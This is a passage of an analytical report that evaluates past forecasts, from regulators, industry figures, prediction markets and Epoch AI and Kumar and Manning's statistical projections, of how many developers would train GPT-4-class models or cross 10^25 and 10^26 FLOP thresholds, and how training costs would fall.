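Willison's count of organizations included some that had only adapted a model another company had trained. Princeton's entry was a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 9B, and the startup Nexusflow built its Athene models on Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Neither Princeton nor Nexusflow is included in this report's count of developers.

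NVIDIA trains models from scratch, but its four entries above GPT-4 in December 2025 all appear to have been modified versions of Meta's Llama. Its own model, Nemotron-4 340B, was 8 points below GPT-4. That model had probably been above GPT-4 a year earlier, since it had the same score in 2025 as the Princeton model that Willison counted. By November 2026 NVIDIA qualified either way, because several of its newer Nemotron 3 models ranked well above GPT-4.

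A strict count for 2026 also excludes Prime Intellect, because it made INTELLECT-3 by further training one of Zhipu's open-weight models. The loose total below includes every organization with a model above GPT-4 on the board, while the strict total includes only those that trained at least one such model from scratch.

| Date | Models above GPT-4 | Loose total | Strict total |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | about 70 | 18 | 16 |
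| December 2025 | 161 | 26 | 24 |
| November 2026 | 306 | 29 | 26 |

The strict total for 2026 leaves out Beam 1.0 because its maker is unknown. Adding Microsoft would raise the total to 27. Removing the two weakest entries, AI21 Labs and Reka AI, would lower it by two. Each relies on a single model that was only 1 or 2 points above GPT-4 in December 2025, when GPT-4's score had a margin of error of 5 points. About 25 developers is therefore a reasonable estimate for late 2026 based on human votes. The ECI gives a firmer minimum of 12, all of which train their own models. At least ten of them have a model whose whole uncertainty range is above GPT-4's.

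Between the end of 2024 and November 2026, the number of models above GPT-4 more than quadrupled, while the number of developers, by the strict count, grew by about 60%.

Neither total excludes developers that trained on a stronger model's outputs, a practice known as distillation. Developers sometimes disclose this. DeepSeek, for example, published several smaller models as distillations, made by training Alibaba's and Meta's models on the outputs of its own R1. Microsoft trained Phi-4 from scratch, but much of the training text was synthetic, and OpenAI's GPT-4o generated a good part of that. Microsoft is in the ECI count for 2024 only because of Phi-4, so at least one of those nine developers matched GPT-4 with considerable help from a company that was already ahead.

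Nobody can reliably exclude every model trained on another model's outputs, since developers seldom say whose outputs they used and chatbot answers are now common on the web. The strict total therefore counts all organizations that have trained a GPT-4-class model themselves, including any that could not have done so without a stronger model to learn from.

### How far the frontier has moved

By the end of 2024, GPT-4-class models were already no longer close to the frontier. Willison was by then running Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on a two-year-old laptop, and that model scores slightly higher than GPT-4 on the ECI. He wrote that training a model better than GPT-4 had been a huge deal in 2023 but was now barely notable.

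The gap has since become much larger. The leading ECI score was 144.6 in March 2025 and 158.6 a year later. Epoch AI's *Models* puts the best model of September 2026, from OpenAI, at 166, about 40 points above GPT-4. GPT-5 was 24 points above GPT-4 in August 2025, and GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in that series, was 15 points above.

Human votes show a smaller gap. The top model on Arena's November board, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scores 1,527. If GPT-4 still scores around 1,286, as it did in December 2025, people would prefer Gemini's answer about 80% of the time. GPT-4 would win the rest, presumably in large part because many prompts are easy enough for both models to answer well.

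Few developers compete at this level. The ten best models on the ECI in September all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Arena's top 15 in November came from Google, Anthropic and Meta, with none from OpenAI. The two lists differ on who leads, but together they include only four developers.

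## Company counts predicted by regulators, industry and forecasting platforms

Regulators made the clearest predictions because they had to estimate how many companies a new rule would affect. US officials put the number at zero to 15, and the experts who drafted the EU's code of practice assumed about five to 15. Company insiders argued about whether anyone could catch up with the leaders, so their remarks only imply a number. Users of the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold predicted whether or when a particular kind of model would appear, so it is even harder to infer from their forecasts how many developers would follow.

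### The US estimate of zero to 15

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, proposed a rule to carry out Executive Order 14110. As published in the Federal Register (2024), it would have required quarterly reports from anyone in the US who did either of these things, or planned to within six months:

- train an AI model with more than 10^26 operations
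- acquire a computing cluster with a theoretical top speed above 10^20 operations per second and very fast connections between its machines

BIS assessed that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded these thresholds at the time, all of them "well-resourced technology companies".

The cluster threshold is based on computing speed rather than total operations. It is equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100 chips, each performing about 10^15 operations per second. Running at 40% of its top speed, such a cluster would need 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. The two thresholds therefore cover many of the same companies, but the cluster threshold also covers a cloud company that rents out its chips and never trains a model.

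BIS's range of zero to 15 companies was very likely right. No known model had passed 10^26 FLOP by then, and the first, Grok-3, came out five months later. By the end of 2024, only seven US developers had a known model trained with even a tenth of that compute. For the true number to exceed 15, at least nine other companies would have needed an enormous cluster or a secret training run.

A range can contain the right answer and still be too wide to be very informative. If the true number was three, a forecaster who considered every number from zero to 15 equally likely would have given it a probability of 1/16, or about 6%. One who considered every number from two to five equally likely would have given it 25%, and would deserve much more credit. BIS attached no probabilities to its range, so treating every number in it as equally likely is only one way to read it.

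BIS probably knew more than it published. In January 2024, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models, and it treats survey answers as confidential. It also allowed for 5,000 hours of paperwork a year across all new respondents, which would be odd if it seriously expected none. With 15 respondents, that is about 333 hours each.

It also had little reason to be precise. The estimate appears in a passage on whether the rule would burden small businesses, which it defines as those with at most $47 million in annual revenue, with lower limits in some industries. The rule would not burden small businesses whether two technology giants or 15 had to report.

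The range covers only US persons, because the proposed rule applied only to them. That category includes foreign branches of US companies and anyone located in the US. A French or Chinese developer with no US presence could pass both thresholds without being counted. *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, describes the proposal more broadly, as a requirement for the world's leading AI developers and cloud providers.

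BIS did forecast that the number of companies covered would increase over the next few years, though it said updates to the thresholds might limit the increase. If the thresholds had stayed fixed, the forecast would look right so far. The number of developers known to have passed 10^26 FLOP has gone from zero to between one and three, and about five US companies probably have enough chips to do so. Both counts are still well below 15, but they leave out companies that qualify only because of their clusters.

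Nobody can check how far BIS would have limited the increase, because the White House revoked the executive order in January 2025, three months after the comment period for the proposed rule closed. The quarterly reports, which could have replaced the range with an exact number, apparently never started.

### The EU's "handful" of companies

EU lawmakers reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023. In a Bloomberg story published by Fortune (2023), experts said that GPT-4 was the only model that would automatically meet the threshold for the strictest rules. The story mistakenly gives the threshold as 10^25 operations per second, when it is a total of 10^25 operations.

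The experts counted one company, which was probably one too few. On the evidence available now, three other models had reached 10^25 FLOP by the end of that year. GPT-4 Turbo doesn't change the number of companies, because OpenAI made it too, and Inflection-2 is a borderline case. But the count also omitted Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which was announced that same month. Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute is more than twice the estimate for GPT-4.

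The Commission let developers determine whether the strictest rules applied to them. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*, a report on the Commission's press conference after the deal, calls it completely unclear who those rules were meant for.

A year later, the European Commission wrote in its *General FAQ* that "a handful of companies" were developing models with systemic risk, the AI Act's term for the category with the strictest rules. It added that this might change.

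Whether "a handful" was right depends on which developers are counted. Eleven had passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024. Inflection and Aramco were borderline cases, and Zhipu and ByteDance may not have offered the relevant models in the EU, the only market the Act covers. Excluding those four leaves seven, which could loosely be called a handful. The legal category also doesn't depend only on compute, and the Commission may have had only the best-known companies in mind.

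The most specific EU figure came in July 2025 from the independent experts the Commission had appointed to lead the drafting of its code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. They said they had drafted the part on systemic risk "assuming only about 5-15 providers" would be subject to the systemic-risk rules. Their statement appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of that part of the code.

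| Date | Who | Number of companies | Developers known at 10^25 FLOP or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Experts in the Bloomberg story | 1 | 3 |
| Late 2024 | European Commission | "a handful" | 11 |
| July 2025 | Leaders of the code's drafting | "about 5-15" | 12 |
| July 2026 | European Commission | "a limited number" | at least 13 |

The last column counts developers worldwide and includes borderline cases, so it's somewhat higher than the number that EU law would cover. The figure for 2026 is the count from the end of 2025.

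The assumption of five to 15 was correct when the experts published it. It holds whether one counts all 12 developers, only the nine that are not borderline cases, or only those likely to offer their models in the EU. It could still be too low if several of the models with unknown training compute came from additional developers.

But the experts gave the number at least partly to persuade the Commission to keep the rules narrow. They argued that the Act targets risks specific to the most advanced models, and that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP might soon stop singling those out, since by some estimates hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. Their suggestions included raising the threshold, giving companies a quick way to contest their classification, or using criteria other than compute.

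Regulators' forecasts are hard to score because the European Commission, according to a later version of its FAQ, may change the threshold or add others so that the law keeps singling out the most advanced models. Suppose that 30 companies pass 10^25 FLOP by 2028 and the Commission raises the threshold to 10^27, which only eight of them have passed. A forecast of "5-15 regulated companies" would be right, but a forecast of "5-15 companies above 10^25 FLOP" would be far too low.

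### No official EU count in 2026

By 2026, the Commission should have been able to replace these estimates with a count, because developers had been obliged to notify it of such models since August 2025, but it still described the number only in words. In a Q&A last updated in July 2026, it said the code's safety chapter was relevant to "a limited number of providers". *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, also from the Commission, said that "most of the relevant providers" had signed the code. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP, but the Commission listed it as under review.

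The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Its announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), reports that more than 180 organizations have signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, but doesn't give the number of developers of systemic-risk models. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models three weeks later. The office presumably has its own list of these companies.

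Even a published list might not match the counts at 10^25 FLOP. Nearly every model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list was released before August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into line with the Act. A developer that passed the threshold in 2024 and then stopped training large models might not appear on an official list for years, if at all.

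Outsiders have tried to count from public documents instead. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports 39 such summaries and another 20 models that the researchers thought should have had one. The total of 59 models is not an estimate of how many passed 10^25 FLOP, because the Commission treats a language model as general-purpose from 10^23 FLOP, a hundred times less.

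It would also be difficult to count developers from such filings. Google published one document for a whole family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones for models in the same family. Among Chinese developers, the researchers found a summary only from MiniMax. They found none from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or Huawei, although all four had recently released models.

### Three claims about catching up

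In the first half of 2023, people at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made claims that are now used as shorthand for how concentrated AI development would be. None of them said how many companies there would be, and each had an interest in being believed. OpenAI stood to gain from having fewer rivals, the Google employee wanted to change Google's strategy, and Anthropic was raising money.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in India in June 2023 that it was hopeless to compete with OpenAI on training foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. Taken alone, this implies that OpenAI would still have almost no serious competitors in the future. Within 18 months, 16 organizations had each trained a model that ranked above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, so on that reading Altman was wrong.

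But Altman was answering a narrower question. An investor had asked how three Indian engineers with $10 million could build something substantial, and Altman added that they should try anyway. The pessimism was mostly justified for a team like that. In late 2024, the European Commission still put the cost of training a model at the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the tens of millions of euros, not counting the cost of learning how to do it. Better training methods later made it possible to match GPT-4 with less compute, but by then OpenAI had a newer model.

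The best counterexample is xAI, which Elon Musk launched the month after Altman's remark. Less than two years later, it became the first developer known to pass 10^26 FLOP. This refutes Altman's general claim that newcomers could not compete. But xAI had far more than $10 million, and his narrower claim about newcomers with only that much appears to have held.

The Google memo that leaked in May 2023 seems to imply the opposite. In it, a Google researcher argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", or lasting advantage over competitors. Meta's LLaMA model had leaked earlier that year, and hobbyists were improving it at very low cost. The researcher expected free models to catch up with closed ones and urged Google to work with the people building the free ones.

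The memo was right if it meant that no company could keep GPT-4's level of performance to itself. About 25 developers have now matched GPT-4, but other companies took longer to catch up than the memo's tone suggested, and OpenAI's lead on Epoch AI's index lasted almost ten more months. The memo looks much less accurate if it meant that no company would have a lasting advantage at the frontier, because in September 2026 the ten best models on the index all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

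The memo was less accurate about how others would catch up. It emphasized cheap changes to existing models, but only two of the 18 organizations above GPT-4 at the end of 2024 had relied on them. One was Princeton, whose fine-tuned model is the kind the memo's author had in mind. Many more groups may have adapted an open-weight model for their own purposes without submitting it to a leaderboard, so the memo may have better predicted who would have access to the technology than who would develop it.

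In a 2023 pitch to investors, Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. A growing number of GPT-4-class developers is not evidence against this prediction, because a company can match a model from 2023 and still be far behind the leaders of 2026.

It's too early to judge the pitch's prediction because the later cycles have barely begun, and the evidence so far is mixed. The leading group is small, as Anthropic expected, with only four developers among the top models on Epoch AI's index and Arena combined. But developers can still catch up with a particular model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, matched GPT-5's index score about eight months after GPT-5 came out. The test is whether companies outside the leading group in 2026 join it in, say, 2028. Anthropic was wrong if several do and may have been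 right if none do, although a shortage of money or chips could also keep them out, even if having trained the best models gave the leaders no special advantage.

### Questions on forecasting platforms

Metaculus is a site that combines forecasters' estimates of probabilities and dates. One of its questions, *When will an AI model trained with the following orders of magnitude* (2024), opened in March 2024 and concerns models that the general public can download. For each of a set of power-of-ten multiples of GPT-4's compute, forecasters give a date for the first such model trained with that much compute.

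An answer to this question gives the date of the first release, not the number of developers. If one company released such a model in 2027, the question would resolve the same way whether 20 others followed within a month or none did for five years. The release would give everyone access to a very large model without showing that anyone else could train one.

Using GPT-4's compute as the unit causes another problem, because OpenAI never disclosed it. On Epoch AI's central estimates, Grok-3 used about 22 times as much compute as GPT-4, more than the first power of ten. But if GPT-4's true figure were at the top of its error range, about 31 times the central estimate, Grok-3 would have used only 0.7 times as much as GPT-4. A fixed number of FLOP would have been a better standard, though estimates for the newer models would still be uncertain.

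Metaculus has a companion question on when models of these sizes will be released in any form, downloadable or not. The site has shown a date of 22 May 2029, presumably for one of the larger multiples, since Grok-3 had probably passed the smallest by February 2025. The forecast can't be scored without knowing which multiple it refers to.

Seventy-three traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money called mana, bet about 24,000 mana on *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?* The market resolved N/A, meaning that neither side won.

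The question's creator required the open model to beat GPT-4 on "at least X" major benchmarks and promised to specify X later, but never did. A model that beat GPT-4 on six of ten benchmarks could therefore have counted as a "yes" or a "no", depending on X. The creator also required the AI research community to agree that the model was better, but set no standard for agreement. The comparison was with the November 2023 version of GPT-4, not the original, so a correct "yes" would have required more than a GPT-4-class model.

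Traders argued mostly about what "open source" meant. The criteria required a freely available codebase. One trader thought Meta's Llama 3.1 405B failed this test, while another pointed out that Meta had published its training code. Requiring the training data as well would have made "yes" almost impossible, because companies are reluctant to release copyrighted text. Traders asked for clarification, but the market's creator seemed to have stopped using the site.

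The market price therefore reflected both whether traders expected a model with downloadable parameters to beat GPT-4 and whether they expected Manifold to accept such a model as open source. A trader who was 95% sure of the first but gave the second only a 40% chance should have put the chance of a "yes" at 0.95 × 0.40, or 38%. Someone who saw only the price would have taken that trader for a sceptic about open models. Doubts about the criteria seem to have affected trading to some extent. One trader offered to bet 2,000 mana on "no" at a probability of 35%, and explained it as a hedge against how the site's moderators might interpret the criteria.

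The question would have had an answer if its standard had been clearer. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched the original GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index in July 2024. A question about the number of developers could have been equally definite: "On 31 December 2024, how many organizations will have a model that they trained from scratch ranked above GPT-4-0314 on Chatbot Arena?" The answer would have been 16.

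## Statistical models of how many AI models would pass a threshold

Regulators published no method for their estimates of how many companies a rule would cover. In spring 2025, two research groups published projections and explained every step, but they projected the number of AI models above a compute threshold, not the number of developers. Kumar and Manning released theirs in April, and Epoch AI released its own at the end of May. Both came too late to count as forecasts from 2023 or 2024, though they mostly extend trends that people already relied on in those years. Kumar and Manning fitted their projection to 296 models released from 2017 to 2023, and Epoch AI based its main trends on data from 2010 to 2024.

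In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues used a simpler version of the same reasoning to calculate that the largest models would pass 10^26 FLOP that year if training compute kept growing fourfold annually. Grok-3 passed it in February 2025, less than two months late. They also expected the largest models to use over 1,000 times the training compute of a 10^24 FLOP model by 2026, or more than 10^27 FLOP. By September 2026, nobody had publicly documented a training run that large.

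Epoch AI's staff made their own forecast in July 2024. Their 90th percentile estimates averaged 25 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, so they thought a higher number was unlikely. They were right, since only two to four such models were known at the start of 2026. But a 90th percentile doesn't show what number they thought most likely.

### From total compute to a number of models

Kumar and Manning start with all the compute used for AI and work down to individual models:

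1. They project the growth of total AI compute. Training compute in Epoch AI's data grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while Romeo Dean's compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, has total AI compute growing 3.4-fold a year. Kumar and Manning give Dean's figure three times as much weight, which works out at about 4.1-fold a year, and add some random variation.
2. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to serving users, running experiments and other work.
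3. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023.
4. Within each size band, they draw models at random until those models have used up the band's compute. Then they count how many are above each threshold.

They run this 1,000 times with different random inputs and report the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the results.

The pattern in the third step is surprisingly regular. In each year of the data, it roughly follows this formula:

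share of compute used by models of size m or smaller = (m / largest model)^k

The exponent k has stayed between about 0.9 and 1.1. If it is exactly 1, 90% of a year's training compute goes to models trained with more than a tenth of the largest model's compute. In 2023, for example, the largest model was Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and about 90% of that year's training compute went to models above 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

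### The largest-model share

The formula gives sizes only relative to the largest model, so Kumar and Manning also need that model's size. They set it using the largest-model share, the fraction of a year's training compute used to train the largest model. GPT-3 accounted for 46% in 2020, Google's Minerva for 15% in 2022, and GPT-4o for about 10% in 2024.

The largest model's share of compute is the part of the projection that comes closest to counting developers, because it limits how many can train a model that big. At most two developers can do so if the share is 50%, and up to 20 can if it is 5%, assuming each trains only one. Kumar and Manning expected more developers to train at the largest scale, citing newcomers such as xAI, Inflection and Mistral. They therefore drew the share for 2025 to 2028 from a range of 5% to 50%, with values around 16% the most typical.

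The choice matters a lot for the number of models. Suppose k is 1, so the top size band gets 90% of the compute, and take a typical model in that band to be about 0.32 times the size of the largest (the midpoint on a logarithmic scale). Then:

models in the top band ≈ 0.9 / (0.32 × largest-model share)

The formula gives about six models for a share of 50% and about 57 for a share of 5%. For 16% it gives 18, slightly more than the full simulation's medians of 14 to 16 a year.

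### Kumar and Manning's results

The table gives cumulative totals for the end of each year, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

| End of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

By contrast, the median number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest is 14 to 16 in every year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. A regulator with a fixed threshold would therefore have to deal with more models each year, while one whose threshold moved with the frontier would have a fairly steady workload.

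Kumar and Manning tested the projection by running it for 2020 to 2023 and comparing the results with the actual numbers of models above 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. All 12 totals were within the 90% intervals. Kumar and Manning call this considerable evidence for the later intervals, which seems too generous because they had fitted the projection to data that included those same four years. Four of the 12 totals were also zeros that the projection could hardly have got wrong, and some of the intervals were very wide. For models above 10^23 FLOP by 2023, the interval was 36 to 128, and the actual number was 54.

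The result for 2024 is a better test, because Kumar and Manning left that year out of the fit. Their median was 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and the observed number was 24. The 21 on Epoch AI's later list would also be within the interval. However, they set the size of the year's largest model to the estimate for GPT-4o, so the result is not a pure forecast.

Giving equal weight to the two growth rates raises the median forecast for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026 from 77 to 90. Assigning far more compute to training, as in Epoch AI's economic model GATE, raises it to 114. But the GATE version gives 46 models for 2024, nearly twice the observed number, so it is probably wrong for this purpose.

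Another variation gives a larger share of compute to small models, to account for small models missing from Epoch AI's database. With k between 0.5 and 0.7, the median forecast for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028 more than doubles, to 359. For k between 0.7 and 0.9, the paper prints the same numbers as for the GATE version. This looks like a copying error, because the 2024 figure of 46 is far above the results for both higher and lower values of k.

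### Epoch AI's three scenarios

Epoch AI works in the other direction, starting with the largest training run and then filling in the smaller ones. Three of its six inputs determine the size of the largest run: investment in hardware, how much computing speed a dollar buys, and how long the run lasts. At the start of 2025, the largest clusters cost about $3 billion. At $30,000 per H100 chip, including servers and networking, that buys 100,000 chips. If each does 10^15 operations per second at its top speed and reaches 40% of that, a 100-day run uses:

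100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

This is close to the estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok-3.

The other three inputs are the number of notable models released each year, the number of those that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and the distribution of compute among the rest. For the third, Epoch AI starts with the historical distribution of training compute around its trend line. It adjusts the top of this distribution to contain the chosen number of large models, draws a year's worth of models from it, and counts those above each threshold.

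Epoch AI varies investment and the two model counts to create three scenarios:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, near the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
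| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median scenario has about 10 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026. Epoch AI considers the outer scenarios plausible extremes but assigns them no probability, so the range of 10 to 80 isn't comparable to Kumar and Manning's 90% interval.

Epoch AI checked whether there would be enough electricity for all this training. Early versions of its scenarios had a $300 billion cluster in 2030 in the median case and a $2 trillion cluster in the aggressive one. Both needed an implausible amount of electricity, so Epoch AI cut the figures to those in the table. The aggressive scenario still needs about 700 gigawatts for training in 2030, roughly seven times what Epoch AI expects all AI data centers to have.

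The two projections agree fairly well, but both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models and make similar assumptions about how concentrated compute is in the largest model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest training run uses about 20% of all training compute.

### Which inputs matter, and the back-test

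Epoch AI varied its inputs one at a time, from the lowest value to the highest. In the first years, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP depends heavily on how many developers' models come close to the largest run in training compute. By 2030 that hardly matters, because the frontier is far above 10^26 FLOP and most of the models counted are well below that frontier. The total number of notable models then matters much more. The shape of the distribution matters throughout, and using the pattern of 2010 instead of 2017 can change the results by up to a factor of two.

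Chip efficiency and the length of training runs matter much less than investment. Epoch AI's uncertainty about them spans a factor of three to ten, while its investment scenarios span a factor of about 300 by 2030, including the uncertainty within each scenario.

For its back-test, Epoch AI used only older data to predict the number of new models in 2024. Its predictions were off by an average of five models across four thresholds when it used data up to 2022, and by 8.5 when it used data up to 2019, before GPT-3. An error of five is tolerable for a threshold that 20 new models passed that year, but it would be very large for 10^26 FLOP, which none had passed. The back-test also used a simpler method than the projection itself, since it extended the trend in training compute directly instead of deriving it from investment.

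### How the projections have done so far

| Threshold and date | Kumar and Manning | Epoch AI | Known models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, end of 2024 | 23 (18–27) | – | 24 |
| 10^25 FLOP, end of 2025 | 45 (32–64) | – | at least 36 |
| 10^26 FLOP, end of 2025 | 7 (3–11) | about 10 | 2 to 4 |
| 10^26 FLOP, end of 2026 | 24 (12–38) | about 30 (10 to 80) | 2 to 4 by September |

The figure of 36 is the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list plus Grok 4, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and GPT-5. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, which is above the lower threshold but below the higher one.

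At 10^25 FLOP, Kumar and Manning's projection looks accurate. The known minimum for the end of 2025 is within their interval, and the true number is surely higher. If developers kept releasing two such models a month after May 2025, the 2024 rate, the total would have reached about 47 by the end of 2025 and would be about 71 by the end of 2026, both close to the projected medians.

Both projections look too high at 10^26 FLOP. Only four models were known at that scale at the end of 2025, even counting the uncertain cases, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.5. That number is near the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval and less than half of Epoch AI's median.

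The projections for 2026 could still prove correct if developers have trained more models above 10^26 FLOP without disclosing the compute. About five developers have enough chips to train models that large. If each had trained two such undisclosed models, the total would be at most 14, just inside Kumar and Manning's interval. If each had trained one, the total would be at most nine, which is below the interval and slightly below even Epoch AI's conservative scenario. Reaching Epoch AI's median of 30 would take more than five undisclosed models per developer. That seems like a lot, but it's hard to rule out because these companies release new models so often.

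### Missing data or fewer large runs

Reporting delays probably explain little of the shortfall at 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI aims to add major models to its database within two weeks of release. Long delays mostly affect smaller models, which may take years to reach the 1,000 citations that would make them notable.

The notability rules don't explain it either. A model qualifies if its training cost more than $1 million, and a run of 10^26 FLOP costs far more. The rules matter more for thresholds far below the frontier. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 were notable and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. If the frontier reaches 10^28 FLOP in 2028, as in the median scenario, the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP will be as far below it as 10^22 FLOP was below the largest models of 2023. The projections would then miss many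 models that pass the EU's threshold.

Missing disclosures are a bigger problem. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, training data size or training time for several of their most compute-intensive models.

Developers probably also changed how they used their chips. In September 2025, Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute. If they had followed the trend for the very largest runs, which grew fivefold a year, their compute would have increased more than 50-fold over those two and a half years. Developers were instead getting cheaper gains from post-training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also describes reports of poor returns from larger pre-training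 runs, which the disappointing reception of GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm.

Neither projection allowed for this shift. Kumar and Manning's data ended before it began, and Epoch AI called the effect of newer reasoning methods on training compute an open question. Kumar and Manning's central inputs imply that the largest run would be about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 figure is a little below the estimate for Grok 4, but the 2026 figure is three times the largest run Epoch AI knew of in September 2026. Unless the largest runs of 2026 are secret, the projection seems to have gone wrong mainly in that year.

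Epoch AI's assumption that the number of notable models with known compute will keep growing also looks doubtful. In its median scenario the number grows by 18% a year, and even the conservative scenario adds three or four a year. But Stanford HAI, using Epoch AI's data from February 2026, counted 119 notable models of all kinds in 2023, 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025. Some of the drop may disappear as Epoch AI adds older models, which is how it explained most of an earlier decline. These totals include models without compute estimates, so they are a check on the direction of the trend but not on the exact growth rate.

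### Why the projections don't give a number of developers

Neither projection assigns models to developers. Epoch AI named forecasting the number of developers as a priority for future work because it would show how competitive AI development will become. Its conservative scenario assumes that only one or two developers sustain the highest level of investment.

The largest-model share gives only a maximum number of developers, so it doesn't solve the problem. GPT-4o's share of about 10% in 2024 meant that at most ten developers could have trained a model at its scale. Epoch AI estimates that five developers (OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Zhipu and xAI) had a model from that year with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 80% of GPT-4o's compute. The share can also be low because a few companies each trained several large models.

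The projected number of models can't be reliably converted into a number of developers, because the number of models per developer has been changing. Above 10^25 FLOP, it rose from 1.3 at the end of 2023 to 2.2 a year later and about 2.8 by mid-2025. Kumar and Manning's median of 77 models for the end of 2026 would mean about 28 developers if the ratio stayed at 2.8, but only about 15 if it rose to five.

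## The price of a fixed amount of training compute

More developers can pass a fixed compute threshold only if more of them can pay for the chips. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, contains the fullest cost projection from 2023 and 2024. It projected that the first training run of 10^26 FLOP would take place in early 2024 and cost about $155 million, and that the price would fall to $30 million by 2029. The starting price was about right. Chip rental prices then fell until late 2025, but a shortage has since pushed them back up, so by late 2026 the run was no cheaper than in 2024.

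### How Scharre built the curve

The projection uses three estimates from Epoch AI:

- GPT-4's final training run cost $50 million and used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.
- The training compute of the largest models doubles every 7 months.
- The computing speed that a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years.

Compute was growing faster than hardware was improving, and developers covered the difference by spending more. The two doubling times imply that the cost of the largest run doubles every 9.7 months, or grows about 2.4-fold a year.

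A run of 10^26 FLOP is about 4.8 times the size of GPT-4's, so at GPT-4's price per operation it would cost roughly $240 million. But the largest run needs about 16 months to grow that much, and by then a dollar buys about 1.54 times as much computing. That gives the $155 million. From then on, the amount of compute stays fixed and only the hardware improves:

cost after n years = $155 million / 2^(n / 2.1)

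After five years, the divisor is 2^(5/2.1), or about 5.2, and the cost is about $30 million. (Scharre drew a separate and much steeper curve for the cost of matching a fixed level of performance, which better algorithms also reduce.)

Scharre concluded that only a relatively small number of actors would be able to train at this scale in the 2020s. He gave no number, though he thought a handful of labs could already do it. His conclusion also assumed a ban on releasing the parameters of such models, which is odd, since a ban would affect who can use a model much more than who can train one. He described all of this as what would happen if trends continued, not as a prediction, but we can still check whether they did.

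### The first run and what it cost

Scharre dated models by when their training ended, so he put GPT-4 in 2022. By that standard, Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, probably came almost a year later than he forecast. OpenAI may have reached the forecast level of compute sooner. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 from about May to September 2024, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. Even 40,000 of them running for 90 days at 40% of their top speed would perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. In that case, Scharre's date was only about half a year too early.

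To check the price, the compute has to be converted into dollars. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = FLOP / (top speed × share of top speed reached × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

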